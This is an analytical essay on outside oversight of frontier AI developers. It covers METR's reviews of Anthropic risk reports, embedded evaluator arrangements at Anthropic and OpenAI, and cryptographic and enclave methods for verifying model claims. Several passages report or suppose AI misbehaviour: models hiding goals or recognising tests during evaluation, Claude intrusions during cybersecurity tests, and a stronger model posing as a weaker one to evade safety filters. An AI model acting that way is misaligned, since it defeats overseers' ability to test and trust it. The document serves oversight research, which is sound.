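An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed or answered many of the issues between the two versions. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. It also thought the model might recognise a test without writing that down, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence from alignment tests. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because the models were not capable enough to do much damage.

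METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR had an "informal understanding" that the review was meant to stop leaks, not to approve conclusions, but this would have given METR little protection if the two had fallen out.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the risk report. METR found them fairly small, justified on balance and marked wherever they occurred. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised one redacted passage that mattered to METR's judgement. An outsider who has read both versions can tell the public that the company made no unmarked cuts, which readers of the redacted version could not establish themselves.

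### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and a revised version dated 3 March, and advised readers to rely on the first review. This practice is useful because if a company corrects its report in response to criticism and the reviewer publishes only a verdict on the corrected version, readers cannot tell how good the company's unaided work was.

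METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour by the model that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

The May 2026 review was harsher. It covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of such automation leading to a catastrophe as very low, basing part of its argument on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Earlier METR research had also shown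 how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the results.

The miscount probably changed very little. If ten employees were asked a yes-or-no question, and nine said no and one left it blank, counting the blank as a no would give ten out of ten. Ten noes would be unsurprising at the usual 5% level even if up to about 26% of all staff disagreed. With nine noes, the figure is 28%. The small sample creates far more uncertainty than the miscount does. But readers who saw only Anthropic's summary could not recount the answers, so this kind of mistake will usually go unnoticed until an outsider sees the data.

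METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The risk report also relied heavily on material that the public could not see. METR received some of this material but, unlike in 2025, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it from the public.

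In both reviews, METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion came partly from events anyone could observe, while the private material it saw mostly informed its criticism. An insurer who read only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would miss this and might think METR had approved Anthropic's methods, which it had found inadequate.

### What Anthropic found when it prepared files for METR

A company may also find more in its own records when it knows that an outsider will read them. The fourth of Claude's intrusions during cybersecurity tests came to light after Anthropic had assembled transcripts for METR. Anthropic was already searching its records, so it might have found the intrusion without METR's involvement. As in the checklist episode, where Anthropic's first answer changed after METR asked for more, the company already had the relevant evidence.

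This benefit arises as long as the company expects someone else to look, even if the outsider is not especially skilled or strict. That expectation works best against carelessness, because a company that wanted to hide an incident could leave out the transcript.

### Two reviews under tight terms

On 1 September 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how far another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could contribute to AI research. The work was unpaid. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model and its reasoning for ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final wording, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

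METR states these terms at the top of its own page. They matter because readers tend to treat an evaluator's section of a system card as independent, and here the company had supplied most of the evidence and could propose changes to the wording. The sign-off meant that METR did not have to endorse anything it thought false, but readers could still be given softer phrasing that both sides accepted.

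The review that followed on 20 October gave Anthropic even more formal power, since the company could redact any part of it or veto it altogether. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of the August report for METR. They describe the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all of its own conclusions.

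Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low, but they credited the models' limited capabilities more than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the low rating will not carry over to more capable models, because the main reason for it will no longer apply.

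Anthropic allowed this criticism, which is some evidence that it does not use its veto to protect its image. The evidence is limited because readers cannot tell how many critical reviews a company has blocked unless reviewers have the right to disclose a veto.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, in its longest recorded stay at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

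Two and a half people working for eleven weeks put in about 28 person-weeks of work, while every thousand Anthropic employees put in 11,000 over the same period. A team of that size can investigate one question well but cannot monitor the company.

METR's access was unusually deep in some respects. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of it as "unprecedented". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. METR saw forecasts for a future model, measurements from several stages of training, and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to those models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR therefore had the kind of interviews and internal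 records that Brundage and colleagues place at level 2 of their AI Assurance Levels, but not the direct testing of a system that they expect even at level 1.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The public part of their evidence is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores.

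| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| Range from uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called the guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measure something different from the company's progress, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the computers to run it. If Anthropic had published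 only the polls, outsiders could easily have mistaken the 12 for an estimate of how much faster the company was progressing.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

During the same stay, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97 times. It considered "roughly two" a more informative description for the public than "less than two".

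The public phrase was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the figure was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about it. If an estimate of 1.97 could easily be wrong by 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure is below 2 is only about 54%. Anthropic believed its estimate ran high, which would raise that chance somewhat. Even so, a reader who saw only the public phrase could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5, and would have been much surer than Anthropic that the true figure was below 2.

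Anthropic's current safety framework also uses a twofold threshold. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out this definition and reports that Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. From the public version, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's comparison uses a different starting period from Anthropic's rule, so "about twice as fast" does not by itself establish whether Anthropic has crossed it.

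METR was more cautious in its formal verdict, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the longer assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

When an estimate falls just short of a threshold that would bring new obligations, a company that writes its own report will be tempted to say only that the estimate was below the threshold. That statement would be true, but it would hide how close the estimate was. Outsiders can guard against this by asking for the estimate and its margin of error whenever a company reports that it is below a threshold. A company that refuses for reasons of secrecy could still let an evaluator state whether the estimate was close.

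### Conclusions without the evidence

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Under the terms described at the start of the assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing.

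Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If AI really is speeding up its research, publishing details of how it does so could help rivals speed up theirs, which would be bad for Anthropic and arguably for safety. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, defended the redactions on these grounds and conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa adds that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and thought readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

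A redacted report can convince readers only as far as they trust the evaluator that wrote it. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and sees an 80% chance that the evaluator is always right and a 20% chance that its verdict is no better than a coin toss. If the evaluator endorses the claim, the reader's belief in it should rise to 90%, but no higher. Published evidence could raise it further, because the reader, or someone the reader trusts more, could check the reasoning.

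METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information that Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the published argument, which relies on benchmark scores, but that it had permission to publish only part of it. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the private evidence changed the minds of sceptics, which makes their conclusion somewhat more credible.

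METR's terms at Anthropic changed considerably over the year.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What Anthropic could do to the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Review it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit it | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes by METR |
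| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so | Most of the key evidence removed |

Anthropic removed the most material from the report it could no longer veto, probably because METR had learned much more that was worth hiding in eleven weeks with internal data than it could have from reading one document. Deeper access tends to widen the gap between what an evaluator knows and what it can show, even if the contract improves. The evaluator's right to say that this gap exists matters most for readers, and METR had secured that right by November.

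### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the idea to bank regulation, in which supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and said that Anthropic would adopt it without waiting for others.

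Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wanted evaluators who understood how tests of frontier models can go wrong, held no shares in the company, and did not depend on it financially or operationally. It said it aimed to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

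According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work but kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). This is an improvement on the review published five days after the announcement, which was done under earlier terms that included a veto.

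Permanent access also addresses a weakness of every review described so far, which is that reviewers who arrive to assess a finished report see the evidence its authors chose to collect. A team already inside the company can notice decisions as staff make them and ask about things that never reach a report. Whether METR's six people can do this will depend on whether staff talk to them freely and on how Anthropic responds when METR asks for something it would prefer not to show.

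### OpenAI's version

Earlier in 2026, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had three weeks of deep access at OpenAI to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR spent more than three times as long at Anthropic studying the speed of research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's proposal by promising to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because each assessor gets only the resources that its particular evaluation needs. An assessor with access to selected records is much less likely than an employee to come across a problem in a part of the company that no one asked about.

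METR's first task was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR could set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. This scope is good for investigating one important run, but outsiders learn nothing from it about the others.

Apollo planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team would test four claims, including that OpenAI's training had not given its models an incentive to subvert their developers and that the models had not tried to do so in internal use. These claims are specific enough for evidence to refute, unlike most promises in safety frameworks.

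Apollo's publication terms also improve on earlier ones. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

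This last term lets outsiders learn something from a company's silence. In most disclosure by AI companies, they cannot tell whether a company has withheld something or had nothing to show. Under this term, if OpenAI refuses to sign a statement that Apollo has put to it, readers know that the question came up and that OpenAI would not put its name to an answer. OpenAI might refuse for a good reason, such as doubt about whether the employee was right, but a careful reader will still think less of the claim, and OpenAI knows this when it decides. The drawback is that Apollo may have to leave out an employee's remark that is true and important but that Apollo cannot confirm.

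Goodfire's role is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but customers and regulators should not count it as assurance unless Goodfire also reaches conclusions for them to rely on.

### Whether METR is independent enough

The sharpest criticism of Amodei's proposal came within days. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, and that the comparison with bank supervisors is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Gyges makes four objections, which are not equally strong.

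The first concern is personal ties. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with a close personal relationship to someone at a client would normally have to withdraw. METR's openness about the ties helps readers allow for them but does not remove them. So few people can judge a frontier model that a strict rule might leave nobody to do the work, but that is a reason to state the ties in every report, not to ignore them.

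The objection about money is weaker. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the grant to reach METR. Donors with a stake in Anthropic could in principle want gentle reviews, but they would have to influence METR through two other organisations. The tokens are a more direct concern, because the company under review supplies them. METR says it uses tokens and access from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would hurt more than a single project.

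Gyges is right about the staffing numbers. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Six people cannot verify everything a company of that size does. They could still answer a few well-chosen questions each year, as METR did in the autumn, and this would be useful as long as nobody described it as full supervision.

Gyges treats the lack of legal authority as the least of the objections, but it may matter the most. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its supervisor away, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR knows this. METR is in a similar position to an auditor who fears losing a client, except that it would lose access instead of a fee. That could hurt just as much, because METR exists to study the most advanced models. Withdrawing access would also hurt Anthropic, which has publicly promised it and would have to explain the decision. The promise therefore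 gives METR some protection, mostly against an abrupt expulsion and less against the company slowly becoming less helpful.

METR's published record is the best available evidence of whether these pressures have made it lenient. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November, when Anthropic was about to go public, METR reported that the company might have crossed one of its own warning thresholds, criticised the wording of a public claim, and said that most of the key evidence was missing. METR would probably not have published all this if it mainly wanted to please Anthropic.

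Yet in all five reviews METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low. The models may really have posed little risk, in which case a strict reviewer would have agreed too. Or METR may find it hard to tell a company that hosts it that its models are dangerous. The five agreements fit both explanations about equally well. METR's response would help distinguish them only if Anthropic rated a risk as low despite evidence to the contrary, and no such case has yet come to light.

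A second evaluator with the same access would provide a better test. Anthropic already works with several evaluators. If two of them answered the same question from the same files without consulting each other, readers could see how much the answer depended on the evaluator. The re-checks in Gujarat did this for pollution readings. The comparison would be less exact for AI, because two honest teams can interpret a test differently, but it would still be informative if one evaluator were always more lenient.

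An evaluator with access and independence must still decide what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies a more developed science than exists. Companies seldom make structured, standard claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, shows how hard it will be to avoid relying on such judgement, since other researchers cannot learn from evidence they are not allowed to see.

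Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask for METR's full assessment, and endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A legislature could read the redacted passages in confidence and say whether they contain trade secrets, as Anthropic maintains, and it would not need the company's goodwill to conduct another review.

<!-- Note to editor, not for print: METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) is left out. The researcher's note says the full report was refused for use, including from elsewhere, and asks you to confirm whether the summary may be used; no confirmation was given. The pages also held no terms for the August 2026 METR/Redwood inquiry (the three-week OpenAI exercise comes from the background digest), no results for the UK AI Security Institute comparison, and no source for the fourth-incident sentence beyond your brief. -->

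## Proof by cryptography and secure hardware

Readers of METR's assessment had to trust METR, because Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. For some narrow claims, a company can remove the need for such trust by publishing a mathematical proof, or a statement signed by a computer chip, that anyone can check without seeing the model. The higher AI Assurance Levels, where auditors account for the possibility of deliberate cheating, would need these tools.

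### Fixing a model in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one number in a model's weights gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to find two files with the same fingerprint. A company that publishes a model's fingerprint therefore commits itself to that model without revealing it. If the company later shows an auditor a different file, that file's fingerprint will not match the published one.

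Commitments take almost no computation. The retailer could publish a fingerprint of its applicants' records at the end of each quarter, which would stop it from altering them undetected before an audit. An auditor could commit to the test questions and pass marks before seeing any results, and reveal them afterwards. If the hidden fact is easy to guess, its owner has to combine it with a long random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise an outsider could compute the fingerprints of "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched.

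A commitment can show that a file has not changed since its fingerprint was computed, but not that its contents are true. If the retailer deleted the records of 50 rejected applicants before computing the fingerprint, the doctored file would still match it.

### Proving a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computer carried out a computation correctly, while hiding some of the inputs. For an AI model, the company publishes a fingerprint C and proves a statement such as:

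there are weights with fingerprint C, and running them on this prompt gives this reply

The reader needs the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof, but never sees the weights.

Anyone can check billions of multiplications without repeating them. In a simplified version of the method, the company's computer records every step and encodes the record so that one wrong step would cause inconsistencies throughout. It commits to the encoded record and then reveals a few places in it, and the reader's computer tests whether these fit together. If half of all places in a false record would fail the test, 100 random checks would all miss the error less than once in a million trillion trillion attempts. The company cannot pick convenient places, because the commitment determines which ones it must reveal. Random numbers mixed into the record prevent those places from revealing the model's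 weights.

A proof system is "sound" if false claims almost never pass. In theory this gives a proof a very large likelihood ratio, but in practice software errors limit it. If an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a flaw would let a false claim through, the ratio is about 100. That would raise a belief from 50% to 99%, compared with 75% for the strict auditor in the earlier example.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

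A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what runs inside. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with this key, a process called remote attestation. Outsiders check the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compare the fingerprint with that of the published software.

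Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs because they add little to the original computation, but outsiders have to trust the hardware and its maker. An enclave can also take the model from the company and the test questions from an assessor without showing either party the other's files. In an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the company runs the model itself and so sees the questions.

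### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons, and that its customers get this same model. An assessor has written 1,000 such requests and wants to keep them secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that could check both claims:

1. The assessor and a regulator agree on the test program and the requests, and publish their fingerprints.
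2. An enclave starts up from published software. The chip signs the software's fingerprint, together with a new public key for sending encrypted files to the enclave. The developer and the assessor both check the signature.
3. The developer encrypts the model so that only the enclave can open it, and the assessor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave takes fingerprints of the model and the test, runs the test, and releases only the total, say 970 refusals.
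5. The chip signs a statement that links the model's fingerprint, the test's fingerprint and the score of 97%. This statement goes into a public log.
6. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another enclave. The software there looks up the statement in the log and stops if the model's fingerprint is different.
7. A customer sends an encrypted question, and gets back an answer with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

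An insurer could check all of this without seeing the model or the requests. If the developer changed the score, the signature would no longer be valid. If the developer tested a cautious model but served a reckless one, the fingerprints would differ. The developer never saw the requests, so it could not train the model to refuse those particular ones.

The developer could still test ten versions of the model and advertise only the best result. Logging the start of every run, as well as the end, would expose the runs it abandoned. The signed statement also covers only what the developer loads into the enclave. When Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms, a check on the model's weights would not have revealed the problem. For the statement to cover the filters, they would have to run inside the enclave too, and the statement would have to include their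 fingerprint.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. Their Amazon enclaves used ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models, and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. If each reply were 200 tokens long, the 1,000 requests in the example would take about 30 hours in the enclaves, compared with about 17 minutes on a GPU.

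The paper puts the cost of using the enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices it lists imply about 48 times ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU). The lower ratio matches the price listed for an ordinary processor without an enclave, $2.61. The paper predicts that GPUs with built-in enclaves will reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but the score measures only the compressed model. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a less capable copy could make the original look safer than it is.

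### How fast the proofs have become

Zero-knowledge proofs for AI were very slow until recently. In 2024 South, Camuto and colleagues, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs*, showed how to use such proofs to certify that a model with secret weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* describes another system from that period, zkLLM, which could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters and took 15 minutes per inference (one run of the model). As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and described them as infeasible for large models.

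In November 2026 Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the work needed for a proof depends on the smaller number, which is one reason FlashProve is fast.

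The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A single Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can then prove about 110 tokens a second if it handles 24 requests together. Proving one full-length request on its own takes about a minute. According to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. The customer downloads about 19 megabytes per request and can check the proof in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

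| Demonstration | Model | What it proves | Speed | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Up to 13 billion parameters | An output came from a particular model | 15 minutes per inference | Thousands of times |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | 8 billion parameters, compressed | A test score came from a particular model | 1.84 tokens a second | About 48 times the cost of a GPU |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters, compressed | A reply came from a particular model | 110 tokens a second | 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time |

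FlashProve is still far from everyday use. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too few for a long conversation or for an agent's work on a software project. It also requires a model that, like Maverick, activates only some of its parameters at a time. Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress".

Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, so a large service could not prove every one. But FlashProve produces the proof after the reply, so an outsider could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9.5% to the GPU time. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, a random sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one reply the provider could not prove. The provider would have to sign every reply when it sent it, so that it could not later deny having sent it. *zkGPT*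 (Qu, Sun and colleagues) suggests that regulators query a service anonymously, demand proofs, and penalise a provider that fails to supply them.

Outsiders also need a reason to trust the proof software. Claude helped write FlashProve, and Anthropic considered its choices hard to audit, so the team wrote computer-checked proofs of the main security guarantees. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the computer-checked protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that checks proofs deserves the most scrutiny, because a flaw there could let a false proof pass.

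Anthropic published its code, so others can repeat its speed tests. Attestable, a start-up whose product is meant to replace self-reports, has reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, also on one H100. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that, as of 12 August 2026, Attestable had released nothing that would let a third party re-run the test, so the figure is a self-report.

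### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to the whole computation and then reveals only randomly chosen parts. On Llama 2 7B, this cut the time the provider needed from minutes to milliseconds. Any one check can miss a small deviation, so the method suits audits backed by penalties.

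*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of a model's internal activity while it produces a reply. The fingerprint can reveal a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker needs a copy of the model to compare against, so the method works well for open models but not for frontier models whose developers keep the weights secret.

### True statements that mislead

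All these methods establish integrity, meaning that a particular computation ran as described. A company can still use a correct computation to mislead people. In July 2026 a blogger launched a supposed AI model called QED-1, which scored 100% on all 15,023 questions of a public arithmetic test. obsecurus later revealed in *Flawed Model QED-1 Does Math ×60,000 Faster Than Claude* that it contained no AI model, only a program that matched questions against fixed patterns. A cryptographic proof of the score would have been valid, but a customer who took the score as evidence of general reasoning would have been wrong.

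A developer could choose an easy safety test and prove cryptographically that its model passed. The proof rules out a forged score, but an expert still has to judge the test.

Secure hardware is harder to trust when an AI company runs its own data centre, because the company has physical control of the chips that are supposed to verify its claims. According to noze, the H100's attestation does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves and note that outsiders who use their prototype have to trust Amazon.

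One proposal is to run the same test on hardware from several makers. Suppose each of three makers has an independent 5% chance of having a broken enclave. An outsider who required all three to agree would accept a forged score only if all three were broken, a chance of one in 8,000. But any one broken enclave could leak the model or the test, and the chance that at least one is broken is about 14%. A developer worried about theft may therefore prefer to use only one maker.

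A proof covers only the computation it accompanies, which is the hardest limitation to overcome. *FlashProve* (Blanco, 2026) describes a scenario from Anthropic's own work in which a more advanced system runs in place of the authorised one and poses as the weaker model to avoid safety filters. Customers who demanded proofs would detect the switch in the replies they checked, but they would not detect a model that ran on other machines and never answered a customer. To rule that out, inspectors would have to find all the company's chips and account for what each had done, which raises the difficulties of compute accounting again.

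It is easier to prove that software does not do something when the whole program runs inside an enclave. Many AI providers promise "zero data retention", meaning they keep no copy of a customer's requests. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that such promises state a policy but give customers no evidence that the software enforces it. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported signs of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests covered by zero data retention, and the routing service OpenRouter withdrew 125 endpoints (connections to providers' models) from its zero-retention list. An enclave with published software and no permanent storage could supply the missing evidence. Anthropic has described a related system, developed with Pattern Labs, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read customers' data.

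### What behavioural tests cannot rule out

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that recent AI rules increasingly call for evidence that even well-designed tests of a model's behaviour cannot supply, such as evidence that the model has no hidden objectives. They base this on a survey of 21 laws, policies and other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They checked only four against the original text and used secondary sources for the rest, so the survey is less solid than their central argument.

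That argument concerns a model that hides a goal whenever it is being evaluated. Such a model produces the same test results as a model without the goal, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the goal is absent, however many tests it covers. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for checking other things, such as whether a model has a certain ability or whether its bias stays within set limits.

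The argument is weaker if tests can sometimes expose a model's hidden goal. If 40% of test programmes exposed it, a clean record would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and would raise an outsider's confidence that the model has no hidden goal from 50% to about 63%. But nobody knows the actual detection rate for frontier models. METR raised a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of evidence from inside the model. Their example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

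- A linear probe is a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to predict something, in this case whether a request is one the model should refuse.
- In activation patching, researchers alter or switch off parts of that activity. If refusals then drop sharply, those parts help to cause them.
- A before-and-after comparison shows whether the pattern appeared during safety training.

The verifier or another independent body would set minimum standards before the evaluation. For example, the probe would have to rank a request of the right kind above one of the wrong kind at least 95% of the time. The verifier would then repeat the developer's analyses inside an enclave, within a fixed budget such as one day on one H100, and publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7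 to 70 billion parameters. They call full patching aspirational for models above 405 billion.

In the cited research, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. These are good results, but deception may be rare in normal use, and most flagged replies could then be honest. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest ones. The tested replies also came from scenarios involving concealment, and a hidden goal that arose by accident during training might look different inside the model.

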